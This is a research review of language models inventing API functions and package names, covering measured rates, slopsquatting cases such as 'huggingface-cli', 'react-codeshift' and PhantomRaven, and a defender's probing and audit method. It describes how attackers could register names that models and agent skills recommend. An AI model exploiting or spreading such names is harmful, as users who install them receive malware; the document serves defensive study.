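A call can match a function's definition and still fail. For example, "json.loads" accepts any extra named parameter and passes it to another function, which rejects "ignore_comments". Conversely, Cipollone and colleagues note that some parameters they count as nonexistent may work, because a function can accept parameters that its definition doesn't list.

Running the code catches the failures, but an error message doesn't always show whether the model invented something. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran code that six older models had written for three sets of Python tasks. They report that 8.1 to 40 percent of the answers used library features that don't exist, judging by four types of error message. They also inspected 600 of these failures and found that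 vague tasks had caused 37 percent of them in one set and 34 percent in another, so the published rates are too high. For instance, a task might mention a "dataset" without saying that the test would supply an array rather than a table.

They also tried static analysis, which inspects code without running it. They estimate that even much better tools would catch only 49 to 77 percent of the failures, partly because a value's type in Python can depend on the data.

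Asking another model to judge the code is easier but less reliable than checking it against the real definitions. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compared the two methods on code that two models had updated for changed libraries. The check against definitions raised no false alarms, while the model judge flagged 8 valid calls in one set of code and 10 in the other, and missed 8 real inventions in each.

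### Common and rare functions

Jain and colleagues wrote 622 short tasks, each of which needs one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. To estimate how often each function appeared in models' training data, they counted how often its name occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They call a function rare if its name occurs at most ten times and common if it occurs more than 100 times.

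GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, wrote a valid call for 94 percent of the common functions but only 39 percent of the rare ones. In about a third of the rare tasks it called a function that doesn't exist. In another fifth it called the right function with parameters that could not work, and in 8 percent it called a real function that does something else.

One remedy is to give the model the relevant documentation, which raised the share of valid calls from 42 percent to 87 percent for StarCoder2-3B, a small model. The function's name and a list of its parameters were enough for most of the gain. The full documentation was 13 times as long and added only two points.

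Search tools, however, sometimes find the wrong page. To test this, Jain and colleagues built a search that returned the right page half the time. These are GPT-4o's valid calls:

| Documentation supplied | Common functions | In between | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| For every task | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Only when the first attempt looked doubtful | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

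Supplying documentation every time helped a little with rare functions but greatly hurt performance on common ones, because wrong pages led the model to miss calls it would otherwise have gotten right. A search that is right only half the time is a harsh test, but StarCoder2-3B needed one that was right more than 80 percent of the time to avoid doing worse on common functions.

In the last row, the program examined the model's first attempt and fetched documentation only if the function was missing from the list of real ones or the model had given some part of its name a probability below 0.8. Checking the list matters most for persistent errors, because a model may produce them with high confidence. It also works better here than for packages, because nobody outside Amazon can add a function to its list. Neither test catches the error when the model confidently uses a real function for the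 wrong job.

Models can still write code that fails when they are given the right documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 older or smaller models to write code using 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent for the models' training data. With only a short description of the change, 75 percent of the answers adopted it, at least in part, and 43 percent of those ran. With full documentation, 66 percent of the answers that adopted the change ran. Some of the remaining failures came from wrong parameters or from behaviour that the documentation did not describe.

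### Results for newer models

Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from spring 2026. In one task, the model has to name a function from its description. The table shows the results for PyTorch functions that changed between versions.

| Model | Right function | Real but wrong function | Function from another version | Function that never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
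| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |

They conclude that most errors come from confusing real functions, not from inventing them. GPT-5.5 did confuse real functions more often than it invented them for all three libraries, but Gemini 3 Flash invented PyTorch functions nearly four times as often as it picked wrong ones. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, invented functions fell by about three quarters but wrong choices by only a fifth. If this continues, a growing share of the errors will be wrong choices of real functions, which a lookup can't find.

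Functions from other versions are almost absent from the table, but outdated usage appears in other ways. When GPT-5.5 had to list a changed function's parameters from memory, 4 to 6 percent of the parameters it listed belonged to another version, and 6 to 16 percent had apparently never existed. Parameters that never existed were less common in calls it wrote as part of real code, at 2 to 5 percent. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Ashik and colleagues, found that 25 to 38 percent of the calls it examined were to deprecated functions, which the owner advises against using but may not have removed. The study deliberately looked at places where such functions were likely, so the rate doesn't apply to code in general.

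Giving models a description of the function improved their accuracy by 10 to 20 points when they completed real code, but stating the library's version made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 still did worse on recently changed functions, even though its training data runs to December 2025, later than every version in the test. Cipollone and colleagues think accuracy depends on how much code using a version existed by the time of training. This fits what Jain and colleagues found about rare functions.

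The models had no tools in these tests. In a separate run, Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, but the model never used it. A model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge has no reason to search.

Fan and colleagues got mixed results with search. They asked programming questions about four languages, with two follow-ups per question, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained an invented installation, import or function call. With search, the rate of wrong answers fell from 32.2 to 15.8 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning but rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the inventions were function calls. Many questions were obscure, such as one that asked for five Scala libraries that do the same specialised job. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, so the rates probably contain errors of the kind that *Hallucination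 Inspector* found.

### Whether an outsider can claim an invented function

The attack fails at the fourth premise for nearly all of these errors. Only a library's maintainers can publish a new version of it, so an attacker who knows that models keep inventing a certain pandas function has nothing to register. Similarly, only the company can add a function to its own servers.

The usual harm is therefore broken code, which wastes time, or code that runs but is less safe than it looks. A server that relies on the ignored "timeout" option could run out of connections while it waits for slow replies. Old functions can also be a risk. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of the library versions that models choose, cites Wang and colleagues' work as evidence that models recommend deprecated functions even when newer versions offer safer ones.

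There are two exceptions. A model may attribute the invented function to an invented package, or suggest such a package after the function fails, and an outsider may be able to register the package's name. Code that calls an online service may also contain an invented address, and if nobody owns the domain, an attacker can buy it and receive whatever the program sends there.

Giving a model more of the surrounding code may make invented packages rarer. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software, extra context cut the share of Go API errors that involved a nonexistent package, whose name an attacker could register, from 23.2 to 3.9 percent. The share that involved a nonexistent function in a real package rose from 71.2 to 85.9 percent, but because these are shares of the errors, the rise doesn't mean that models invented more functions.

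### What the owner can do

The owner of an API can use a list of the functions that models keep inventing to predict what users will try. The first table includes "read_jsonl", for example, but pandas already reads JSONL files through "read_json" with the setting "lines=True". The pandas developers could add "read_jsonl" as a second name for this, have the error message point to the right call, or state in the documentation that the function doesn't exist.

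Adding an invented function to the interface helps everyone, including users of old models, but the owner then has to maintain it, and code from different models may assume different behavior. A helpful error message takes less work and reaches the programmer or agent when the call fails. A note in the documentation is probably the weakest option, since models often don't look things up. The owner can also have functions reject unknown parameters, so that an invented one causes an error instead of failing silently.

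To choose among the errors, the owner needs to know which ones recur. The studies above mostly record one answer per task, so they show how often models invent functions but not how often the same one recurs. An online service can count failed requests in its own logs. A library runs on other people's machines, so its developers usually have to question the models. This matters most for private APIs. Gao and colleagues point out that models are more likely to invent things there because they have seen little of the code. Outsiders often can't check such calls.

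Soundslice, a website for reading and practising music, added a feature that ChatGPT had invented, although it was a product feature and not a function in an API. Adrian Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes this in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*. The site turns photographs of sheet music into playable notation. Holovaty began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in its error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text, which Soundslice did not support. After weeks of puzzlement, he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played.

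Holovaty put the number at 5 to 10 images a day for a month or two, or about 150 to 600 in all, according to PC Gamer, which draws on 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. The press reports rely on Holovaty's account, but he was in a position to know because he had the logs and had reproduced the error.

Soundslice considered posting notices telling users to ignore ChatGPT's claim, but instead built the importer and changed the text in its scanning system to mention it. The importer had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. He was glad to help users but felt the company's "hand was forced in a weird way".

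## How often invented names are registered and used

The fifth premise is that someone uses an invented name after an attacker registers it. Fully documenting a case would require evidence that a model gave the name, that an outsider registered it, and that a person or agent installed the package on the model's advice. Registries record registrations exactly, but their download counts don't show who downloaded a package or where they got its name, so the last point usually has to be inferred.

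### The empty package "huggingface-cli"

In December 2023 Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", the command name that models kept giving as a package name, and left the package empty. To see how many downloads come from programs that fetch new packages to inspect them, he also uploaded a control package, "blabladsa123", which nobody had any reason to install. Three months later, he wrote that "huggingface-cli" had received "more than 30k authentic downloads".

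He doesn't give the control's download count or say whether he subtracted it, though the word "authentic" suggests that he did. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. The two numbers may come from different dates or different ways of counting.

Automatic copying probably can't explain even the lower number. In the "crossenv" case, npm estimated that mirrors account for 30 to 40 downloads of each version of a package, so a package would need about 400 versions for mirrors to produce 15,000 downloads. PyPI's traffic may differ from npm's, but probably not by that much. Most of the downloads must therefore have come from people, or from machines that people had set up. There may have been far fewer people than downloads, because many projects reinstall all their packages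 every time they run their automated tests, and one project with the wrong name in its list can add dozens of downloads a day.

It is less clear that models caused the downloads, since somebody who had seen the command in the documentation could easily guess that the package had the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* also calls it unclear whether generated code was the cause. Conffab's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* quotes Seth Larson, who thinks it is probably impossible to count such installations unless the companies that run the models become more open.

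By February 2024, the installation guide for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, also told users to install "huggingface-cli", according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Lanyado found that several large companies used or recommended the package, but he names only Alibaba. The Register describes such businesses as fooled by AI, which is plausible, but whoever wrote the guide may have made the mistake without AI. Before December 2023, running that line of the guide would have produced an error. After Lanyado's upload the line worked, so testing it no longer revealed the mistake, and readers could install the package without ever consulting a model.

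### How "react-codeshift" reached 237 repositories

In the second case, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, collected npx commands from the scripts and documentation of npm packages, and later from GitHub, and checked whether the packages they used existed. The npx tool downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that one missing package, "react-codeshift", appeared in 237 repositories by the time he claimed the name on January 14, 2026.

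Eriksen traced all of the repositories to a single upload of October 17, 2025, which added 47 agent skills written by a language model to a public collection. At least two of the skills included an instruction for the agent to run "react-codeshift". About 100 of the repositories are copies that keep the file in the same place. One user put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

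The name looks like a blend of "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod", two real tools for rewriting code. The model probably invented it, since the 47 skills arrived together and show no sign of human review, but nobody has published the session in which the model wrote them.

This case does not depend on the first three premises. The model may have invented the name in only one session, and people then copied the file. A name with very low persistence can spread this way, and a probe that questions models would probably miss it. Eriksen found the name by searching GitHub, which an attacker could also do, but such a search also finds names that people made up. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, included an instruction to run a package that did not exist.

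The package "react-codeshift" was downloaded about 74 times on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the next five. Eriksen says that an unwanted npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. He concludes that the later 12 came from agents following the skills. They could also have come from people who tried the command, or from other researchers who had found it in one of the repositories. At 12 downloads in five days, the package would get about 70 a month, compared with 10,000 a month for "huggingface-cli" by Lanyado's count.

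### PhantomRaven

In both of those cases a researcher registered the name and put nothing harmful in the package. PhantomRaven is the case that articles most often cite as a real attack. In October 2025 Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software, reported that 126 npm packages were collecting data from the computers that installed them. Together the packages had more than 86,000 downloads. npm had removed the first 21 in August, but the uploader added about 80 more over the next two months.

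Koi wrote that the uploader chose the names to exploit hallucinations. For example, "unused-imports" resembles "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", a real add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code. Koi argues that an assistant might suggest the short name, but gives no example of one doing so. It also reports finding packages that depended on PhantomRaven's packages. It says the developers of those dependent packages had followed AI recommendations, but doesn't explain how it knows.

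People also shorten package names, and ESLint's configuration files accept the short form of a plugin's name. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, reports 88 more packages. It calls the method slopsquatting, but explains one group of names as a bet that developers would leave off the prefix "@graphql-codegen/", a mistake people can make without a language model.

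Other names on the list look like attempts at dependency confusion. Eighteen of Koi's 126 have a scope, such as "@gitlab-test", and resemble packages that a company or project uses internally. Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) suggests that a model trained on leaked code could still produce such names, but no one has shown this for PhantomRaven. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025), which lists 83 further packages, calls the names imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb and doesn't mention hallucinations. A simple test would be to ask several models for the tools in question and count how often they give the short names, but none of these companies reports having done it.

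The uploader's motives are also disputed. On March 11, 2026, the day after their article appeared, Misal and Raj added that the packages allegedly came from a security researcher known in the community. They still considered the packages malware, because they collected more data than a test would need, were not labeled as research and came from many changing accounts. By the next day, the uploader had replaced the data-gathering code in one group of packages with a harmless script. On March 17, the uploader told Endor Labs that the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable, for disclosure or for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Misal and Raj then softened their article, noting that the packages don't appear to have taken any passwords or keys. But Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* (2026) describes another 33 packages, uploaded as late as April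 26, with a comment saying they were for security testing. Mend.io regards the comment as an excuse prepared in advance.

The 86,000 downloads average about 680 per package. Sonatype calls these downloads "potential victims", but mirrors alone can give a package with several versions a few hundred downloads. Some of the demand seems real, since "unused-imports" was still getting 233 downloads a week in February 2026, months after Koi's report. Aikido lists several possible reasons and says only that this was "potentially" deliberate slopsquatting.

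### Reports from later in 2026

More recent reports leave similar gaps. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, August 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package. The engineer checked the source, found a repository a few days old with hardly any downloads, and didn't install it. If the story is accurate, it includes every step of an attack except the installation. But it is second-hand, and Churchill presents it as a lesson about checking packages.

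OpenSourceMalware, which runs an online show about malicious packages, describes the npm package Events Channel as a hallucinated name that somebody has used for an attack. The package had 168,000 downloads and was still available after people reported it. In October, *Slopsquatting, guía de seguridad para la cadena de suministro* (Maldonado, 2026) counted three real attacks during the year. Any such count depends on how much proof one requires that a name came from a model.

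It also depends on telling attackers from researchers. According to OpenSourceMalware, bug-bounty researchers were responsible for 25 to 41 percent of the malicious packages that entered OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, between October 2024 and January 2025. Some uploaders make the distinction harder on purpose. A package aimed at developers who use the communications service Twilio, which SC Media's *Malicious npm package targets Twilio developers with data-harvesting attempts* describes, introduced itself as an authorised bug-bounty test, and one version could also take users' credentials. (Its name had nothing to do with hallucinations.)

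The number of installations that no person looks at has certainly grown since Lanyado's experiment. Bloom Security estimates from data on dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer. If agents made up names as often as the bare models that Churilov tested, 13 to 18 of those 350 installations would be attempts to install something that doesn't exist. The real number is probably lower because agents can look names up. Bloom doesn't report how many attempts failed.

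### What happened to 2,282 invented names in six months

Individual cases can't show how often invented names are registered, because people don't write about the ones that remain unregistered. Churilov tracked all the names that the five newer models had invented, and an accident made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers.

On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five models shared to PyPI's security team and to Socket, intending to keep it private at first. The next day, the list was mistakenly added to a public folder of the project's code repository and to an open archive. Churilov noticed on July 23 and removed the folder in August, but the list stayed in the repository's history and in the archive until November 7. Someone else's public copy of the repository still contains it. Thirteen of the names had also appeared in the first two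 versions of the paper.

Churilov had never published the other invented names, so they could serve as a comparison group. On November 7, before looking up any registrations, Churilov committed to the groups and the main test in writing. A name counted as registered if a package had appeared under it since the name became public, or since April 30 for the unpublished names.

| Group | Names | Registered by November 7 |
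|---|---|---|
| Published, all | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Published, printed in the paper | 13 | 1 |
| Published, only in the leaked list | 91 | 0 |
| Unpublished, all | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| Main test: published | 87 | 0 |
| Main test: unpublished | 101 | 2 (2.0%) |

The published names were the ones that all five models invented, which makes them better targets than most of the others. For a fairer comparison, the main test compares them only with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models invented. The published names did worse by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Half of the unpublished names that somebody registered were gone within 89 days.

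Churilov calculated that the test could reliably have detected an effect only if publication had raised the share of registered names from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. The interval seems to rule out even much smaller effects, because nobody registered any of the 87 published names. If publication had raised the share to 5 percent, the chance of no registrations would have been only about 1 percent.

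But that calculation assumes that all 87 names were available. PyPI's security team had told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the more than 100 disclosed Python names open to registration, and Socket's review left 12 npm names open. So outsiders could have registered at most 53 of the 104 published names. If each of those had a 5 percent chance of being registered, the probability of no registrations is about 7 percent, so an effect of that size is harder to rule out. The comparison group probably also includes unavailable names, but nobody has counted them.

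Few people may have seen the list, either. The archive had 20 downloads, and there is one known public copy of the repository. The only published name that anyone registered was one Churilov had printed in the paper, where more readers would have seen it. Somebody registered it 47 days after it appeared and uploaded a package with no code. A single registration among 13 names could easily be chance (Churilov gives p = 0.13), but a well-publicised list might still have a larger effect than an obscure one.

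### How rare the attack is

Of the 25 registered names, one is known to have carried malware on npm, which has since removed the package. Another belongs to someone who describes the package as a name reservation, and a third is the empty package from the published group. The remaining 22 contain files that Churilov did not inspect. Some may be attacks, but honest programmers might also choose such plausible names for new projects. Depending on what the 22 contain, between 0.04 and 1 percent of the invented names became malicious packages within six months.

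*Names Can Hurt* seems to suggest a far higher share, since it describes the flagged names already on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But many of those names belong to packages such as "tabula", which are older than the language models.

Churilov's count of 25 includes only names that were free when the model gave them in April 2026, so it leaves out any that an attacker took in 2024 or 2025, perhaps because older models were already inventing them. Churilov looked for such cases separately and found at least 23 names that the models suggested and that had hosted malware before the test. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with its own placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, which no longer has them. The 23 are about 1 percent of the 2,464 candidate names that Churilov checked.

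These names show that models can send people to places where malware has been, but not that the attackers got the names from models. A typosquatter may have chosen the same plausible name independently, or the models may have learned some of the names from articles that list malicious packages. Some of the 23 may also have been researchers' tests, because Churilov identified the malware through OSV, a database where researchers accounted for a quarter or more of new malicious packages for a time.

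Although the rate is very uncertain, systematic slopsquatting of these models' errors on PyPI and npm was probably rare up to November 2026. Probing a model is cheap and registering a package is free, so if attackers were doing both on any scale, the names that all five models invent should have been among the first they registered. In six months, outsiders registered one of those names and left the package empty. This is weaker evidence about attackers who look for names elsewhere, such as in agent skills, and it doesn't show how much damage a single well-chosen name could do. Churilov doesn't report how many downloads the 25 packages received.

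One reason for the rarity may be that attackers have better options. The flaw that Help Net Security reported let outsiders publish new versions of more than 1,500 existing npm packages, which averaged several hundred downloads a month. A hijacked package already has users, whereas someone who registers an invented name depends on models continuing to recommend it. "react-codeshift" got only about 70 downloads a month, even though 237 repositories pointed to it.

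### Whether to publish the names

Spracklen and colleagues published the questions from their 2024 test but share the invented names only with verified researchers. Churilov follows the same policy for the newer models' raw answers. The latest version of the paper prints no invented name that an outsider could register, whereas earlier versions printed 18.

Withholding the names gives limited protection, because anyone can use the published questions to produce a new list. The 39,969 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 cost Churilov $11 and contain all 104 shared names, mixed in with several hundred others. A finished list adds a ranking that shows which names several models share. It also saves an attacker the work of removing import names and other false leads, which took Churilov four versions of the paper. Publication is also hard to undo, as the surviving copy of the repository shows.

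Keeping the names secret makes defence harder, because companies and makers of security tools can't block names they don't know. Private disclosure also works only if somebody accepts the report. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer took reports from outsiders, and that its support site sent them to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to them. PyPI's team reviewed its part of the list, but as of November Churilov was still waiting to learn which 41 names were open.

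The experiment weakens the argument that publishing a list leads to a rush to register the names. It doesn't show that publication is safe, because the list got little exposure and about half of the names were unavailable anyway. A reasonable compromise is to give the registries the full list and publish a name only once it is unavailable, because a registry has blocked it or a researcher holds it, as with "huggingface-cli" and "react-codeshift". Other researchers could then at least test whether models still produce those names. For names that can still be registered, publishing the counts is enough to show the size of the problem.

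## Running the same probe as a defender

Researchers keep their lists of invented names private, so defenders who want one usually have to make their own. The defender may be a registry, a model developer, or a company whose programmers use a coding assistant. All three can follow much the same procedure, but they start from different evidence and can do different things with the result.

| Defender | Where the questions come from | Evidence that outsiders lack | What it can do about a name |
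|---|---|---|---|
| Company using an assistant | Its own programmers' requests | Failed installations on its own machines | Block the name on its own network |
| Model developer | Requests from all its users, as far as its privacy rules allow | Results for models it has not yet released | Correct the model |
| Registry | No user requests, so it has to write its own | Every request for a package that does not exist | Make the name unavailable to everyone |

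### The steps of an audit

1. Draw prompts at random from real requests, and remove passwords, customer data and other secrets. A registry can skip to step 4 and start from the names in its log of failed requests.
2. Run each prompt several times in the product that people use, with its normal settings, search tools and project files. A bare model can have a much higher or lower error rate than the product built on it. Record the versions of the model and the product with every answer.
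3. Extract the names from install commands, requirements files and any commands the agent ran. Names from import lines need a table that links them to packages.
4. Look up each name on the live registry. A company should first set aside the names of its own private packages, because each lookup puts the name into the registry's log.
5. For every name that exists, record when the package was created and whether anyone has reported malware under that name.
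6. Rank the invented names by persistence times the number of people who make the request.
7. Block or report the names at the top of the list, and watch the rest for new registrations.
8. Run the probe again after every update of the model or the product.

The lookups are easy to run. Churilov limited the recheck to one request per second per server, and none of the 14,821 requests hit a rate limit or a server error. npm records when a package was created. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the earliest remaining file, which is later than the package's creation if the owner has deleted older files.

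A package's registration date matters because an attacker may have registered the name before the audit. A model without web search can't have learned about a package registered after its training data was collected. If it recommends one, it has probably invented a name that somebody later registered.

Other details of the package's record can help too. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, combined the usual lookup with a check for packages that are new, have few releases or lack an author or summary. They ran it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The second check raised ten flags that a lookup alone would not have raised, all for the same two packages. The detector gave each flag a probability of about 30 percent, so a company could have someone review the package without stopping the build.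 Hillah and colleagues do not say that either package is malicious.

The two detectors reportedly differ significantly (p = 0.002), but the test counts ten code samples as ten separate pieces of evidence when only two packages were involved. The larger detector also includes everything the lookup finds, so it could never have raised fewer flags. The result shows that the extra check finds something, but not how often it would catch an attacker.

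### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a company's programmers send their assistant 200,000 requests for code in a month. The security team draws 1,000 at random and runs each five times. Invented names appear in 122 of the 5,000 answers, and those 122 answers come from 40 of the prompts. For each of the 40, the team searches the log for similar requests. The table shows five of the findings, with made-up numbers and without the names.

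| Finding | Runs with the name | Persistence (95% interval) | Similar requests a month | Expected mentions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 40% (5–85%) | 300 | 120 (16–256) |
| B | 5 of 5 | 100% (48–100%) | 40 | 40 (19–40) |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% (1–72%) | 150 | 30 (1–107) |
| D | 4 of 5 | 80% (28–99%) | 20 | 16 (6–20) |
| E | 5 of 5 | 100% (48–100%) | 2 | 2 (1–2) |

Finding A comes first because far more people ask the question that produces it, even though B and E are more persistent. E appears every time someone asks its question, but hardly anyone will.

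The intervals come from the exact binomial formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the more common normal approximation for samples of fewer than a few hundred. For B, that approximation would give an interval of 100 to 100 percent, wrongly implying that five runs leave no uncertainty.

With such wide intervals, the order of A, B and C is uncertain. Drawing 50 other requests similar to A from the log and running each once is better than rerunning the same prompts, because other programmers will word their requests differently. If the name appears in 12 of the 50 answers, the rate is 24 percent, or about 72 mentions a month, with an interval of 39 to 115. If the same test on C finds the name once in 50 answers, C falls to about 3 mentions a month (0 to 16), which puts it below D. The team should leave the first five runs out of these new estimates. It picked the prompts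 because a name had appeared in those runs, so those runs tend to exaggerate the rate.

The 122 answers are 2.4 percent of the total, which implies about 4,900 answers with an invented name each month. If each of the other 35 requests comes up only once or twice a month, the 40 findings account for fewer than 300 of these. The rest would come from requests that the sample missed, though some may repeat names already on the list, just as all of Churilov's models invented some of the same names. So besides blocking the names on the list, the company needs a rule that covers names it has never seen, such as allowing only approved packages or holding back very new ones.

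If the log keeps the assistant's answers as well as the requests, the team can search all 200,000 answers for invented names and count how often they appeared. The team would still need the probe to test a new model before the programmers switch to it.

### When the probe finds nothing

Now suppose the team runs 1,000 prompts once each and finds no invented names. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when r is about 0.3 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In general, if there are no errors in n independent trials, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, which is known as the rule of three. For this company, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 600 answers a month with invented names.

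The rule also helps interpret published results. After allowing for import names, Hillah and colleagues found that models invented almost no packages on 189 ordinary Python tasks. But even a model with no errors on 189 tasks could have a true error rate of up to about 1.6 percent.

The rule assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one prompt are not independent, because a model that gets a package right once will probably get it right again. Five runs of 1,000 prompts therefore give less information than single runs of 5,000 prompts. Using 3/5,000 would give an upper limit of 0.06 percent, which is five times too low if the runs of each prompt always agree. When there are no errors, we can't estimate how closely the runs agree, so it is safer to count prompts and use 3/1,000. For a single prompt, five clean runs are weak evidence, since a name with a persistence of 45 percent has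 a 5 percent chance of not appearing in any of them.

When there are some errors, the design effect can be used to adjust the sample size for repeated runs. It is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which equals the number of answers if ρ is 0 and the number of prompts if ρ is 1.

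Suppose that of the 40 prompts in the example, 15 produced an invented name in all five runs, 4 in four, 3 in three, 4 in two and 14 in one. Then ρ is about 0.76 and the design effect is about 4, so the 5,000 answers estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 1,240 independent answers would. The interval for that rate, 2.4 percent, widens from 2.0–2.9 percent to 1.6–3.3 percent. The simplest correction is to average the five runs of each prompt and treat the 1,000 averages as the data. If some prompts have more runs than others, the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) correct for this in a similar way.

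Even a modest correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample when there are many repeats. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. With a correlation of 0.26, the design effect was 5.9 and the effective sample was 407.

An audit should also specify whether it counts prompts or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 test prompts five times each and counted four prompts with a harmful response, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.1 percent of prompts. But users receive answers, and the rate per answer can't be calculated because the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

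Reusing the same prompts helps the team compare two versions of a model, because differences between prompts cancel out. Suppose an update reduces the number of prompts with invented names from 40 to 30, with 20 old errors gone and 10 new ones. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about one time in ten, so the improvement may be luck. The ten new names go on the list, and the old ones should stay, since some people will keep using the older version and its answers may remain in documents and code.

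### Ready-made probes and public questions

A defender without logs can start with garak, a free NVIDIA program that tests language models for weaknesses. It has more than 190 probes, according to garak's *Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit*. Its reference pages list probes for invented packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust, Dart, Perl and Raku. Each prompts the model for code and checks whether the packages it loads are on a list of known packages.

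By default, garak checks names against stored lists instead of live registries. The lists for Python, JavaScript and Ruby date from October 2024, the one for Rust from March 2025 and the other three from August 2025. (An introductory note gives 2021 for the Python list, but the date in the settings is 2024.) According to garak's documentation, stored lists can cause false alarms and miss invented names. Users can supply their own lists, but they should look up each hit on the live registry before acting on it.

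garak's prompts are public, so newer models may have trained on them, just as they may have trained on the 2024 questions that Churilov reused. To check for this, a defender can keep a private set of questions that is similar to the public one and run both after each update. If the error rate falls only on the public set, the model has probably learned those questions and may be no better at others. A company with logs can draw new prompts each month, but it should keep an older set for comparing versions.

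### Does the attacker have the advantage?

An attacker needs only one of the names a model invents, while an outside researcher who tries to protect everyone with a list has to find them all. This description fits a company or a registry much less well.

A probe first finds the names that many people see. A company can also draw its prompts from its programmers' real requests, which an attacker has to guess.

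A company can also defend itself by logging every package that its machines tried to install and couldn't find. If one of those names later becomes installable, somebody has registered it, and the company can block the installation until a person has looked at the package. This works even for names that no probe has found. A registry could do the same for all its users, and an attacker can't see either log.

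Timkovich (2017) proposed in *Malicious packages on PyPI* that PyPI automatically block names that often produce "not found" errors. Donald Stufft, then a PyPI maintainer, had written that others had suggested similar things but that PyPI lacked someone with the time to do it. Seth Larson doubts that anyone can tell how many failed installations come from language models, but a registry can block a name without knowing that. Deciding which names to block is harder, because the log of failed requests also contains the names of private packages and names that honest developers may want. Someone could also flood the log with requests for a name to get it blocked.

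A person would therefore have to review the candidates, and registries have few people to do it. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 900 new PyPI projects a day and over 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference.

Users can notice suspicious uploads that a registry's administrators miss. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), more than 250 new accounts uploaded 1,525 projects without code that summer. The first appeared on June 26, but PyPI's administrators learned of them only on July 8, when there were almost 1,500, from a user whom Claude Sonnet 4 had pointed to a project that did not exist. PyPI thinks the uploader may have named the projects after popular projects' commands, which can differ from the names of the projects themselves, as with "huggingface-cli". PyPI removed the uploads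 and barred new registrations from inbox.ru addresses.

Cost gives neither attackers nor defenders much of an advantage. Churilov's sweep of five models cost about $1,160 at list prices: $629 for the two Claude models, $427 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $94 for GPT-5.4-mini and $11 for DeepSeek V3.2. At those prices, the 5,000 answers in the example would cost between about $1.40 with DeepSeek and $53 with Gemini. An assistant that searches the web and reads project files would cost more.

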